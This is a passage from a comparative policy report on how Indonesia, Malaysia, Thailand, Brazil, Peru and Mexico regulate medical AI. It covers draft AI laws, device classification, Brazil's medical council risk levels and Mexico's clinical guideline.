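| Indonesia | Communications ministry circular on AI ethics (2023) | Two presidential regulations; an AI bill proposed for the 2027 legislative programme |
| Malaysia | National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics (2024) | AI Governance Bill, due in parliament by the first quarter of 2027 |
| Thailand | Guidelines from the government's digital agency | AI law under discussion; the agency consulted on draft principles in 2025 |

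None of the guidance in the middle column carries penalties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Table 1. Comparison of voluntary AI ethics/governance frameworks in Southeast Asia* (2025) shows that the frameworks have different audiences. Indonesia's circular is for public and private operators of electronic systems, while Malaysia's guidelines are also for policymakers and end users.

### Indonesia

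Indonesia is the furthest of the three from an AI law. In June 2026 the communications ministry sent the State Secretariat drafts of two presidential regulations, one on AI ethics and one on a roadmap for 2026 to 2029 (Juwita, 2026, *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch*). Four months later they were still unfinished, according to Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026). In that report, Deputy Communications Minister Nezar Patria named misdiagnosis and leaks of patient data as dangers of AI in health care. The laws it lists as current safeguards, the electronic transactions law and the 2022 personal data law, mainly address data leaks.

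On 17 November an Indonesian parliamentary commission asked to add an AI bill to the 2027 legislative programme. Putra (2026), in *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*, reports that the head of the legislation body would agree only if the academic paper that must accompany a bill was ready, and would otherwise leave the bill for the medium term. The commission's deputy chair argued that Indonesia was falling behind neighbours with detailed AI laws, such as Malaysia and Singapore, but Malaysia's bill had not reached parliament and Singapore governs AI mostly through voluntary frameworks.

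Device law does more for patients than voluntary guidance. Indonesia's health ministry regulates medical devices and registers them under the ASEAN classes. productlist.id's *ASEAN Medical Device Directive*, a commercial guide for companies, lists the classification criteria as level of risk, invasiveness, length of contact with the body and the body system affected. Invasiveness and length of contact don't apply to a program that reads scans, so its class depends on a fairly loose judgement about risk.

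Since 2023 the health ministry has also run a regulatory sandbox, starting with telemedicine. Companies try out new digital health services under the ministry's supervision while it works out how to regulate them. A sandbox suits a ministry that is still learning, but it only covers the companies that take part. Heru Sutadi, who heads an Indonesian technology policy institute, thinks the country's general direction is right. But in Antara News' *Indonesia's AI policies align with global trends, observer says* (2026), he lists technical standards, AI audits and data quality among the things that still need work, and a hospital needs all three to test a tool.

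### Malaysia

Malaysia is closest to a binding AI law. The proposed bill covers developers and deployers throughout a system's life, according to The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026). In October the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, promised testing, human oversight and stricter safety controls for high-risk systems, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026). The government has not yet tabled the bill, so it is unclear whether diagnostic software will count as high-risk.

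On 24 November Gobind told parliament that the bill would introduce a system for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026) adds that the government would connect it to existing channels, with the health ministry covering mental health. The minister's examples were AI companions and chatbots that children may come to depend on. They did not include misread scans, perhaps because device law already covers those.

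The Medical Device Act 2012 includes software in its definition of a device, and the Medical Device Authority's *Classification of General Medical Device* bases a device's class on the maker's intended purpose and a set of rules. When it is unclear whether a product is a device, the regulator decides through a separate procedure, which is useful for software on the border between wellness and diagnosis. Makers of registered devices must report a death or serious injury within 10 days, and a serious threat to public health within 48 hours.

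AI software changes more often than a ventilator does, so a regulator also has to decide which updates need a new review. According to slides published by GHWP (2025), a working party of device regulators, the Malaysian authority is developing a framework for changes to registered devices with an industry association, and is revising its labelling rules for software without physical packaging.

Malaysia also practises reliance. Ng and Loh (2025), in *The Medical Device Authority in Malaysia Releases Second Revised Guidance*, report that the country added Singapore's HSA and the Thai Food and Drug Administration (Thai FDA) to its recognised regulators from 30 September 2025.

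### Thailand

Thailand has discussed an AI law since 2022 without passing one. The digital agency's 2025 principles would have each sector's regulator decide which uses are high-risk, so the health authorities would write the list for health. In Vietnam, by contrast, one list from the prime minister covers every sector. In September 2026, people in Thailand were still debating whether to have a strict law, and the Thai news site Post Today (2026) carried a proposal by the commentator Pachara Naripthaphan to use existing laws first and set standards by risk.

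Thailand's device regulator has moved faster than its legislators. The Ministry of Public Health's *Risk Classification of Medical Devices* (2019) gives consistency with ASEAN as a reason for its classes, which Thailand numbers 1 to 4. The Thai FDA issued guidance on software as a medical device in June 2024 and revised it that October. Thai writing on the subject cites Singapore's HSA guidelines alongside documents from the US FDA and the international device forum, so Singapore's influence extends beyond formal reliance.

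Slides on Thai registration, hosted by Japan's regulator, PMDA, also describe a formal reliance route for devices that Singapore's regulator, HSA, has registered. An abridged route for devices approved by reference agencies needs no assessment by outside experts. Given Malaysia's list, a company could register a tool in Thailand based on Singapore's review, then use the Thai registration in Malaysia. Unless Malaysia excludes such cases, its recognition would rest on Singapore's review, and neither step would add a test on Thai or Malaysian patients.

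Device law also does not cover how doctors use AI with patients. *Medical AI and Thai Medical Device Law* examines the limits of the 2008 device act when AI influences a physician's decision. The act regulates the product and its seller, while professional and hospital rules cover doctors who rely too heavily on AI advice. Thai legal scholars have suggested that, without an AI law, the health ministry could use its powers under the 1998 act on medical facilities to set service standards for clinics that use AI. For now, clinicians mostly have teaching material, such as *Medical AI 101 for Health Professionals* by Ittichaiwong and Veerakanjana, which is on the digital agency's website.

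### Does voluntary guidance work?

Governments can adopt voluntary rules quickly. ASEAN issued its generative AI supplement within a year of the first guide, whereas Malaysia signed the device directive only on 23 April 2020, according to its Medical Device Authority, more than five years after the ministers met in Bangkok. Guidance also costs little to issue, and a government can correct it without going back to parliament. The European Union had to amend its AI Act before most of the high-risk duties had started. A health ministry with few people who understand machine learning may well learn more from a few years of guidance and sandboxes than from enforcing a law it cannot yet apply.

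That argument depends on hospitals using the guidance and on governments hearing what goes wrong. There is very little evidence of either. No survey seems to have asked hospitals in the region whether they follow the ASEAN guide. The guide's case studies cover six organisations that volunteered as good examples. Three are from Singapore, and none is a hospital. Only one works in health, UCARE.AI, a Singapore company known for software that estimates hospital bills. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* expected the guide's effect to depend on how closely governments drew on it for their national strategies, but this prediction does not cover its use in hospitals.

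Learning also requires reports of failure. A company must tell the regulator if its registered device injures a patient in Kuala Lumpur, but if a doctor there follows bad advice from a general chatbot, no device maker is involved and nobody has to report it. Voluntary guidance cannot fix this, because a hospital that reports its mistakes takes a risk that its competitors avoid. Testing also depends on volunteers. The hospitals most likely to test a tool on their own patients are the large teaching hospitals that would probably have done so anyway, while a district clinic will take the supplier's word.

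The most telling evidence so far comes from Malaysia, whose government wants to make testing, human oversight and incident reporting compulsory after two years of voluntary guidelines. It has not published an evaluation that explains why, and public worry about chatbots and children may have influenced the decision more than anything in hospitals. Still, incident reporting would be the cheapest of the three to impose, because it needs a form and someone to read it. Even a ministry that cannot yet judge an algorithm would learn from the reports which tools to examine first.

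## Brazil: the medical council's risk levels while the AI bill waits

Brazil has binding rules on how doctors use AI, although, like the three Southeast Asian countries that rely on voluntary guidance, it has no general AI law. The Senate passed a European-style AI bill in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies has not voted on it. In the meantime, existing bodies have applied their powers to AI in the fields they already supervised.

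| Body | Rules | Who must follow them | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANVISA, the health regulator | Resolutions 657/2022 and 751/2022 | Companies that sell medical software | In force since July 2022 and March 2023 |
| Federal Council of Medicine (CFM) | Resolution 2,454/2026 | Doctors and medical institutions | In force since 26 August 2026 |
| ANPD, the data protection authority | Data protection law of 2018 | Anyone who handles personal data | In force; a sandbox for AI runs until December 2026 |
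| Congress | Bill 2338/2023 | Developers, distributors and users of AI in every sector | Passed by the Senate, pending in the Chamber |

### The bill and its health provisions

The Chamber passed a first AI bill in 2021, which legal scholars and civil society groups criticised as weak on fundamental rights. The Senate started again in 2022 with a commission of jurists, whose draft became Bill 2338/2023. According to *Brazil's AI Act*, a comparison with the EU Act by the law firm Barbieri Advogados, several of the bill's provisions have clear European counterparts. The bill bans some uses, such as social scoring, and puts heavier duties on high-risk systems. Its maximum fine is 50 million reais or 2% of Brazilian revenue, much lower than the EU's €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

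The Brazilian bill puts medical uses on the high-risk list itself, while the EU Act mostly relies on device classes. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, set out the text that a Senate committee approved five days before the full vote. (Their organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, helped draft the original bill and campaigned for it.) The list includes systems that aid medical diagnoses and procedures where there are significant risks to physical and mental health, and systems that decide the priority of emergency calls.

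The condition about significant risks leaves room for argument. The lawyers Oliveira, Hering and Jesus (2025) write in *AI and digital health in Brazil* that the bill would make most health AI high-risk. That seems too broad, since appointment-booking software does not diagnose anyone. Makers of low-stakes diagnostic aids would also argue that their products' risks are not significant.

The bill would give anyone affected by an AI system the right to know that they were dealing with one. Patients affected by a high-risk system could also ask for an explanation of its recommendation, contest it and have a person review it, within the limits of trade secrets and current technology. The developer or the hospital would have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights.

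Under the Senate text of the bill, ANPD would coordinate a national system in which ANVISA and other sector regulators keep responsibility for their own fields. Senators dropped the idea of a central AI authority in mid-2024, partly because businesses did not want a new agency to have so much power.

### Why the Chamber has not voted

The bill reached the Chamber in March 2025. Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, ordered a special committee that May and named Aguinaldo Ribeiro its rapporteur (Congresso em Foco, 2025). The Chamber had held twelve public hearings by September.

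Motta and Ribeiro then agreed that the report would be due on 19 May 2026 and the vote held on 27 May, but neither happened on time. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, quotes Motta on 9 June saying that the report was unfinished and that talks with the Senate had to come first. If the Chamber changes the text, the Senate has to vote again, so a prior deal would save time. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections. By 1 October, deputies had attached 37 other proposals to the bill, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

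TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), a law firm's briefing, attributes the AI bill's delay to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the election calendar. The Senate may also have exceeded its constitutional authority by giving ANPD new powers, because only the executive may propose laws that create administrative structures. The government sent Congress a complementary bill in December 2025 to fix this. The columnist Leitão (2026), in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, instead blames a group of deputies allied with the large technology companies. Leitão says they want to delay the AI bill for as long as possible and then remove its substance. The same group had held up a competition bill for digital markets, but the Chamber passed that bill in early December, as Câmara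 dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais* shows. The AI bill was still stalled in late November.

Issues other than health care are holding up the bill. Barbieri Advogados lists copyright, credit scoring, workers' protections, liability and ANPD's role as the points deputies are most likely to change. Liability would matter most to hospitals, because the Senate text doesn't make clear whether they would have to pay for harm that was nobody's fault, as hospitals in Vietnam do for harm caused by listed robots.

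Passing the AI bill would not change much in hospitals straight away. Congress passed the data protection law in 2018, and the first notable penalty under it came only in 2023. Barbieri Advogados expect a similar delay for an AI law, with no meaningful enforcement until 2030 or later. Until then, hospitals will mostly deal with ANVISA and the medical council.

### ANVISA's rules for medical software

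Resolution 657/2022 sets ANVISA's requirements for software as a medical device, and Resolution 751/2022 sorts devices into classes I to IV. The classification rules for software are close to the European ones, with classes II, III and IV in place of IIa, IIb and III. For classes I and II, the company notifies ANVISA and keeps its technical file ready for inspection. For classes III and IV, ANVISA examines the file before registering the product. Resolution 830/2023 covers laboratory tests.

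By 2023, ANVISA had registered more than 500 software products for diagnosis or therapy, dozens of them with AI features, according to Oliveira and colleagues. South Africa accepts ANVISA as a reference regulator, so its approvals also count there.

Makers of AI software must also describe and justify to ANVISA the databases they used for training. This is useful for a country that imports software, because a reviewer can ask why a chest X-ray program trained only on patients in Boston should work in Recife. As Oliveira and colleagues describe the rule, however, a maker that can plausibly explain its choice of data does not have to include Brazilian patients in it or test the program on them.

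The data protection law applies alongside device law. ANPD can require an assessment of the risks to patients' data, and patients can ask for a review of an automated decision and an explanation of how the system reached it. Oliveira and colleagues describe this as human review, but a presidential veto in 2019 removed the requirement that a person carry it out, so Bill 2338 would add a protection here for high-risk systems.

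ANVISA's rules, like device law elsewhere, do not help when a doctor types a patient's symptoms into a general chatbot.

### What the medical council requires

The medical council's Resolution 2,454/2026 covers a doctor who uses a chatbot, because its duties depend on how the doctor uses a tool. The council adopted the resolution on 11 February 2026 and published it on 27 February. It took effect 180 days later, including for tools already in use, whereas Vietnam gives existing robots about an extra year.

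The council seems to have taken much of its vocabulary from the Senate bill. In CFM (2026), the definitions of an AI system, a developer and a distributor follow the bill's almost word for word. European-style risk tiers therefore already bind Brazilian doctors, although the bill that brought them to Brazil is not yet law. The bill makes a preliminary risk assessment optional for companies and users, but the council made it compulsory.

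Under Article 12, any medical institution that develops or uses AI must assess the system's risk level and tell users what it is. The assessment must cover the possible effects on patients' health and rights, how critical the setting is, the system's complexity and autonomy, its intended and potential purposes, how much people intervene in the result, and the amount and sensitivity of the data.

An institution can therefore consider its own staff when it grades a program's risk, which is not possible with a device class. A program that reads X-rays for tuberculosis might be medium-risk in a São Paulo hospital with radiologists on duty, and high-risk in a town in Maranhão where a general doctor acts on the result alone. But institutions do this grading themselves and have a reason to choose the lower level. They do not have to send the assessment to anyone, although medical councils, prosecutors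 and other authorities can ask to see audit and monitoring reports.

Each institution must also set up internal governance, which includes telling people how its AI tools work and what their known limits are, reviewing the tools periodically, and monitoring their results for differences between groups of patients. If it finds a bias, it must correct the tool or restrict its use. If it cannot remove a serious bias, it must stop using the tool "as provided in article 10, paragraph 2". Article 10 deals with patients' rights and has no paragraph 2, so the reference is probably left over from an earlier draft.

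The technical director, the doctor who answers for the institution's medical work, is responsible for all of this. Institutions that adopt "sistemas próprios" (their own systems) also need a committee on AI and telemedicine under medical leadership. The Brazilian College of Radiology takes this to mean every institution that uses AI in clinical practice, while the law firm Machado Meyer translates the phrase as "proprietary AI systems". Which reading applies determines whether a small clinic that buys one program has to form a committee.

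The duty to inform patients is similarly ambiguous. Article 5 gives patients the right to know when AI has provided "relevant" support in their care, but Article 11 requires doctors to communicate and explain "any" use of AI. A hospital that uses AI to book appointments would have to tell patients under Article 11 but not under Article 5. Doctors must also note in the patient's record that AI supported a decision, and respect an informed refusal.

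The council bars doctors from letting AI communicate a diagnosis, prognosis or treatment decision "without due human mediation". The ban applies only to doctors, so a company whose app tells members of the public what illness they probably have, with no doctor involved, does not break it. TozziniFreire describe it as a ban on AI systems communicating such things directly to patients, which makes it sound broader than it is. The council does not define "due" mediation, so it is unclear whether a doctor could approve a batch of automatic messages without reading each one.

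Finally, doctors must report failures and relevant risks to the competent authorities. Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand have no such duty for general chatbots. But Brazil's council does not name the authorities, and a doctor who reports an AI failure may be admitting their own mistake, because Article 7 keeps doctors fully responsible for what they do with AI.

### Four names and three definitions

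Article 13 names four risk levels (low, medium, high and unacceptable) and refers to Annex II for their definitions. The annex covers only three.

| Level | Definition | Examples or typical systems | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minimal or no potential for harm, and no direct influence on an individual's diagnosis or treatment | Appointment booking, hospital supplies, general health chatbots, translation of medical records, summaries of literature for internal use | Periodic review |
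| Medium | Some potential for harm, which active human supervision and safety controls can reduce | Systems that support important clinical or operational decisions without carrying them out | Regular monitoring, and tests of performance and bias at appropriate intervals |
| High | High potential for physical, psychological or moral harm, or significant effects on public health | Systems that directly influence critical medical decisions, or take automated actions with important clinical consequences | The most rigorous validation, regular audits, continuous monitoring |
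| Unacceptable | None | None | None |

As Machado Meyer point out, the council did not say how often any of these checks should happen.

The missing definition matters because the council also attached no consequence to the unacceptable level. No article bans systems at that level, though readers would probably assume a ban because the label means one in Europe. A system that treats patients with no doctor involved would be an obvious candidate, since Article 18 reserves every medical decision for the physician. But the annex puts automated actions with clinical consequences in the high level, where a hospital may use them with enough checks. The drafters may have had in mind the uses that the bill would ban, such as systems that induce people to harm their own health, but those bans have no legal force yet. The council could clarify the level fairly easily, since Article 12 allows for further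 guidelines.

Some of the examples of low-risk tools are also doubtful. According to the annex, a badly calibrated low-risk tool tends to cause delays or administrative inconvenience at most. That is true of appointment booking, but a program that translates medical records could mistranslate a penicillin allergy as a penicillin prescription, and the doctor relying on the translation may not be able to read the original.

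### The doctor as the safeguard

The council accepts that a fault in a medium-risk system could lead to a bad decision. It considers the risk moderate because it presumes that the responsible physician and the control mechanisms will prevent the harm.

The presumption that doctors will catch a program's errors is reasonable for some tools. When a program marks a possible nodule on a scan, the radiologist can look at the same image and disagree. The presumption is much weaker when the doctor cannot easily check the answer, as with a program that predicts sepsis from dozens of measurements, or when the program misses something the doctor has also missed. Doctors who have little time or lack specialist training will catch even fewer errors. The council cites no evidence on how often doctors catch them, although trials can measure this, and one trial of a language model in Nairobi clinics is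 relevant.

The council's reasoning is also somewhat circular. Because it presumes that supervision works, it requires only regular, not continuous, monitoring of medium-risk tools, so hospitals have fewer chances to discover that supervision is failing. Article 15 also requires human supervision of all AI systems, so every lawful tool has the safeguard that justifies the medium level. In practice, only the word "critical" separates a high-risk support tool from a medium-risk one. A program that flags a bleeding stroke for a radiologist supports a decision that is critical but that a doctor can correct, so a hospital could justify either level.

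This presumption is in tension with the council's statement of reasons, where the council calls for caution whenever there is substantial uncertainty about a tool's safety, with more tests or limits on use until the tool has proved reliable.

If the presumption fails, the doctor bears the consequences. Article 3 protects doctors from undue liability for failures attributable exclusively to the AI, but only with proof that they used it diligently and critically. The council also bars institutions from punishing a doctor for rejecting AI advice on sound grounds, and from imposing targets that subordinate the doctor's conduct. A radiologist might use the rule on targets to resist a scan quota that leaves no time for checking, though the council did not mention workload.

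Vietnam's early drafts used a similar argument to keep tools with a human reviewer off the high-risk list. In Brazil, human review lowers a tool's risk by only one level, and at that level the hospital must still monitor the tool and test it for bias.

### How radiologists applied the levels

The Brazilian College of Radiology (CBR), a professional association, was probably the first body to apply the levels to real tools. Three days after the resolution was published, CBR's *Nota Oficial* (2026) gave the college's "absolutely favourable" view of it. The college estimates that over 70% of the AI tools with ANVISA approval for clinical use in Brazil are for imaging, so the subject matters greatly to its members.

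The college rated the great majority of diagnostic support tools, including models that interpret medical images, as medium-risk. Like the annex, it reasoned that the tools support decisions without carrying them out and that the radiologist can correct errors before they cause harm. A chest X-ray program would therefore be medium-risk in most radiology departments, but high-risk under the EU Act. The college did not list the exceptions, so a department with a stroke program has to work out whether that program is an exception.

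Speech recognition for writing reports went in the low level as an administrative tool. This is harder to defend, because if the software drops the word "no" from "no fracture", the report states the opposite of what the radiologist found. Radiologists read their reports before signing and could catch the error, but relying on that check is the argument for the medium level.

The college was stricter about diagnoses. It took the rule on human mediation to mean that nobody should ever set up a process that approves reports automatically, even for scans that look normal. It thereby gave up one of the main ways AI could save radiologists' time. The college also promised a standard sentence for radiology reports to tell patients about relevant uses of AI.

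The college's view does not bind anyone. Regional medical councils enforce the resolution and refer doubts about its meaning to the federal council. Radiologists also have an interest in a lower risk level, since it means less monitoring and paperwork for their departments. Still, most hospitals will probably follow the college, because they have little other guidance.

### A preference for tools that learn from local data

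Under Annex III, institutions buying AI should favour products that they can adjust to their own setting, train further on local data and audit, over closed systems that do not allow this. Open-source tools qualify, as do commercial ones that permit the changes. A country that imports much of its medical AI might want such a preference in its law.

Hospitals can deal with the problem of foreign training data when they buy a program, after ANVISA has reviewed it. A hospital in Manaus could choose one that its staff can adjust to older X-ray machines, or to diseases that are rare where the program was built. Hospitals that choose this way would also give manufacturers a commercial reason to make their products adjustable.

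The council prefers tools that can be adapted, but it does not require anyone to adapt them or to test them on local patients before use. The closest requirement is to monitor results by patient group, which begins only after patients are exposed. Training a tool further also takes labelled images and people who understand machine learning, which large teaching hospitals have but municipal clinics usually lack.

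Retraining could also conflict with device law. ANVISA's requirements include control of changes to a product, and a hospital that retrains a registered program on its own patients' data may end up with a version that the maker never validated and ANVISA never saw. The council's text requires doctors to use only AI that meets the rules in force, so a hospital that follows the preference for retraining needs to check first with the maker, and perhaps with ANVISA.

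### Does the council have the authority?

The law firm Machado Meyer calls the council's authority over the development, governance and oversight of AI systems "questionable". The council regulates the medical profession, but Article 1 of the resolution also covers research, development and auditing, work that non-doctors do at software companies.

The council does not seem to have answered the objection directly. Its formal basis is the 1957 law on medical councils, and under Article 15 the regional councils supervise compliance "within their competences". That wording suggests a narrow reading, in which the council regulates doctors and the institutions they run, and influences companies only through them. The sanctions fit this reading, since Article 8 provides for ethical penalties only against physicians.

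The objection is much weaker on the narrow reading. A company that wants to sell to Brazilian hospitals will need to supply the information their technical directors must have, even if the council cannot punish the company. However, the council has little power over companies that sell directly to patients, or over tools that nurses use on their own, because nurses have a separate professional council. In parts of the country with few doctors, this leaves much of everyday care outside the council's control.

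### The data protection authority's sandbox

ANPD, which would coordinate AI oversight under the Senate bill, has meanwhile set up a regulatory sandbox for AI and chosen three companies to take part. One works on the security of AI agents and another on managing railways. The third, Prevvine Tecnologia, makes STAIDOC, a medical product built on customised language models.

The first cycle began on 18 March 2026, and ANPD published a monitoring report on 2 July. According to TozziniFreire's summary, the cycle focused on setting up the test environments and identifying technical, legal and operational difficulties. One finding was that the companies and the University of São Paulo's AI centre needed to communicate better. Prevvine was using a tool called HarpIA for evaluations with medical professionals, but the summary includes no results on the quality of STAIDOC's answers.

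The later cycles, which run until December 2026, cover digital security, transparency and data governance. They may help ANPD, the data protection authority, to coordinate a national system, but they will not establish whether STAIDOC gives good medical advice. If STAIDOC's purpose makes it a medical device, ANVISA is responsible for examining that question, and a hospital that adopts it must also assign it a risk level under the medical council's resolution.

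## Peru and Mexico: a general AI law and a medical device route

Peru already has a general AI law with European-style risk levels, while Brazil's Congress is still debating one. The duties in Peru's law have applied to larger private health companies since September 2026. Mexico regulates AI in health care through its medical device rules, and this year its Health Ministry added a guideline for hospitals. Peru borrowed mainly from the EU AI Act, and Mexico from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) and the US FDA.

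### Peru's law and its regulation

Peru's Law 31814 of July 2023 promotes AI for economic and social development and makes the Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation, part of the prime minister's office, the national authority. The implementing regulation, Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros' *Decreto Supremo Nº 115-2025-PCM* (2025), contains the detail and appeared in the official gazette on 9 September 2025. Osterling's *Entró en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), a law firm's alert, confirms that it entered into force on 22 January 2026. CELE, a legislative observatory, describes the regulation as broadly following the European model.

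The regulation prohibits some uses, allows high-risk uses under conditions and treats everything else as an acceptable risk. The prohibited uses include manipulating people's decisions, mass surveillance without a legal basis and predicting crimes from a person's profile. The prohibitions don't mention health care, but Article 23's ban on "autonomous lethal capacity" in civilian life could affect it, because the ban includes decisions without human supervision that can cause physical harm. The drafters presumably had weapons in mind, but the maker of a machine that adjusts drug doses on its own might want to ask the Secretariat whether the ban applies, since it accepts such queries.

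### The health wording beside the European text

Parts of the high-risk list in Article 24 are close to Annex III of the EU Act, and others have no European counterpart.

| Subject | EU AI Act | Peru's regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Access to care | Public authorities' decisions on who is eligible for essential services, including health care | Deciding access to health services and complementary services, by anyone |
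| Emergencies | Sorting emergency calls, dispatching help and triaging patients | Setting the order of priority in emergency care; calls and dispatch not mentioned |
| Diagnosis | No entry; covered through device law | Guiding screening, assessment, suggested diagnosis, management or prognosis, where this can significantly affect wellbeing |
| Medical records | No entry | Evaluating sensitive personal data, including electronic medical records |
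| Health insurance | Assessing risk and setting prices for individuals | No entry |
| Infrastructure | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and utilities | Managing critical national assets, with health among the services named |
| Emotions at work and school | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | High-risk, with the same exception |

The entry on diagnosis is the largest addition. In Europe, diagnostic software is high-risk because notified bodies must check it. Peru has no notified bodies, and its drafters instead listed diagnosis itself as a high-risk use. A program that only suggests a diagnosis is therefore high-risk even when a doctor makes the decision. The entry on schools exempts systems that complement a teacher's assessment without replacing it, but the health entry has no similar exemption for systems that assist doctors. Of the countries discussed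 so far, only Peru has an AI law in force that makes most diagnostic software high-risk.

The entry on records is probably too broad. Read literally, it covers a program that translates or sorts medical records, and Brazil's medical council puts translating records at its lowest level. The condition about significant effects on wellbeing might narrow the entry, but in the Spanish text it follows the words on diagnosis and does not clearly apply to records.

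Peru weakened the European rule on inferring emotions. The gazette lists this use of AI in the same item as diagnosis, in words that closely track the EU ban. A Peruvian hospital could therefore use AI to infer its nurses' moods if it met the high-risk duties and the data protection law, whereas a European hospital could do so only for medical or safety reasons.

### What a Peruvian hospital must do, and when

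Public and private hospitals must have human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Their staff must be trained to resist being swayed by a system's results, and must be able to stop, correct or override it. Hospitals must also tell users in advance, in plain terms, what the system is for and what kinds of decisions it can make.

A private clinic must keep an up-to-date register of how the system works, its data sources, the algorithm's logic and the expected social and ethical effects. A clinic that buys a foreign program needs the maker's help to complete the register, but the regulation does not expressly require the maker to give it. A public hospital must carry out an impact analysis before it develops or introduces a high-risk system, run security audits before and during use, and publish the source code of publicly funded systems.

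Article 32 makes the impact analysis voluntary for private companies, although *IA en el Perú* (2025), by the Peruvian digital rights group Hiperderecho, lists it among the measures for both the public and private sectors. The Secretariat promotes awards for companies that do the analysis.

| Who | Start of the duties |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Health; larger private health companies | September 2026 |
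| EsSalud (the social health insurer), regional governments, public universities; small companies | September 2027 |
| Microenterprises; larger municipalities | September 2028 |
| Smaller municipalities | Optional |

Regional governments run most public hospitals outside Lima, so most places where an impact analysis is required have another nine months to prepare.

The regulation leaves out several of the EU Act's main safeguards. It has no conformity assessment, no requirement to measure a system's accuracy, and no duty to report serious incidents to a regulator. Public bodies handle AI incidents as part of information security, which is poorly suited to clinical errors such as a missed tumour. The closest thing to local validation is a general principle that people should check the data for accuracy and representativeness. Peru puts more diagnostic software in the high-risk tier than Vietnam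 does, but requires much less of it.

### Supervision without fines

The Secretariat can demand information, issue technical alerts and give binding opinions on what the rules mean, but it cannot fine a hospital. It reports public officials who fail in their duties to the Comptroller General, and passes other suspected violations to the authority with jurisdiction. Anyone can raise an alert on a government web page. People who think an AI system has harmed them can go to the consumer protection agency, the data protection authority or the cybercrime police. The health minister signed the decree only because he was standing in for the justice minister. The regulation does not name the health ministry's device regulator or the agency that supervises hospitals.

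Peru's Congress has published a bill that would make breaches punishable under each sector's own sanctions, which could involve the health authorities in enforcement. There is no sign that the bill has passed.

The decree also provides no new money, so each institution has to pay for compliance from its existing budget. On 9 September 2026, as the first duties fell due, the government began a 90-day reorganisation of the Ministry of Health (Gestión, 2026). That day, in El Comercio's *Luis Dyer sobre reforma del sector* (2026), the health minister acknowledged that the ministry lagged technologically and described a plan to connect its information systems. The ministry will therefore find it hard to list the AI systems its hospitals use, let alone analyse their effects.

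### Mexico's three classes

COFEPRIS, Mexico's health regulator, sorts devices into classes I to III, with III the highest risk. Software that diagnoses, treats, prevents or monitors disease needs a registration like other devices. In August 2022, CPFEUM, the commission for the Mexican Pharmacopoeia (the official book of standards), put a draft appendix on software out for comment (*Consulta a usuarios de la FEUM 2022-3* (2022)). Three years later, its *Consulta a usuarios de la FEUM 2025-4* (2025) proposed adding software as a seventh device category.

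The classes predate medical software. They depend largely on whether a product is established in medical practice and how long it stays in the body, criteria that are of little use for classifying a program. According to rapath's *AI/ML Devices*, an anonymous guide for manufacturers, software that diagnoses serious conditions autonomously is likely to be class III, and software whose advice a doctor can override is likely to be class I or II. The guide identifies no device rule specific to AI as of early 2026.

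The definition's boundary is also unclear. According to the consultancy Artixio, a COFEPRIS listing excludes software that analyses and interprets medical data, "especially for following epidemics", unless it is a necessary part of a piece of equipment. A manufacturer could try to argue that this exclusion covers a program that interprets one patient's scan, though such a program seems to fit the general definition of a device.

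COFEPRIS does not seem to have issued its own AI guidance since then. It has published a checklist for software registrations, according to *Inteligencia artificial en dispositivos médicos; el reto de regularla*, a column in El Economista (28 October 2026). In the column, the head of the device industry's association says the government's digital health reform has no AI chapter because the industry asked, during drafting, for health AI to go through COFEPRIS. The association and the pharmaceutical chamber were still proposing AI guidelines to the regulator.

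### The Health Ministry's guideline

The main new text is the health ministry's guideline on AI in clinical care (Secretaría de Salud, 2026), which lists COFEPRIS's commissioner among its contributors. It states that it is compulsory for public, social security and private institutions. But it gives no date of publication in the official gazette, and Mexican administrative law generally requires such guidelines to be published there before they can create obligations. A private hospital could therefore dispute that it is bound.

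The guideline adopts the forum's grid for software, but merges categories III and IV into "high" risk and renames II "moderate" and I "low". High corresponds to COFEPRIS class III, moderate to II and low to I. The ministry calls these equivalents indicative only, and COFEPRIS still decides the class.

The ministry made two useful changes to the grid. First, software counts as "determining" a decision, the highest level of influence, if the doctor relies mainly on its output and cannot independently review the basis for it. The FDA applies a similar test to clinical decision support. A program that predicts sepsis from dozens of measurements would probably reach that level even though a doctor formally makes the decision. Brazil's medical council, by contrast, presumes that the doctor will catch the program's errors. Second, software that acts without a person involved in each case is always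 high-risk, and is acceptable only if it has a very narrow purpose and strong clinical validation.

A separate rule for general-purpose models requires the hospital to declare what it will use the model for, and the declared use determines the risk level. Staff must check every output that has a clinical effect, and the hospital must block undeclared uses. The rule covers a doctor's use of a chatbot at work, which device law does not cover, but not a patient's use of one at home. In November 2026 President Claudia Sheinbaum announced that the ministry and technology companies wanted to develop an AI app for medical guidance (GlobalMedia's *Secretaría de Salud apostará por app con IA para orientación médica*). The government also wants to prevent existing chatbots from giving risky medical advice, according to HoyTamaulipas' *Buscan regular respuestas médicas de ChatGPT y otras inteligencias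 artificiales* (2026). An app that advised patients without a professional checking each answer would be hard to reconcile with the ministry's own guideline.

High-risk systems need clinical validation on data representative of the Mexican patients they are used on, continuous monitoring and an annual performance report. Hospitals must record what the system recommended, what the clinician decided and what happened to the patient, and audit for signs that staff accept its output uncritically. If hospitals keep these records, they could show how often clinicians correct the software.

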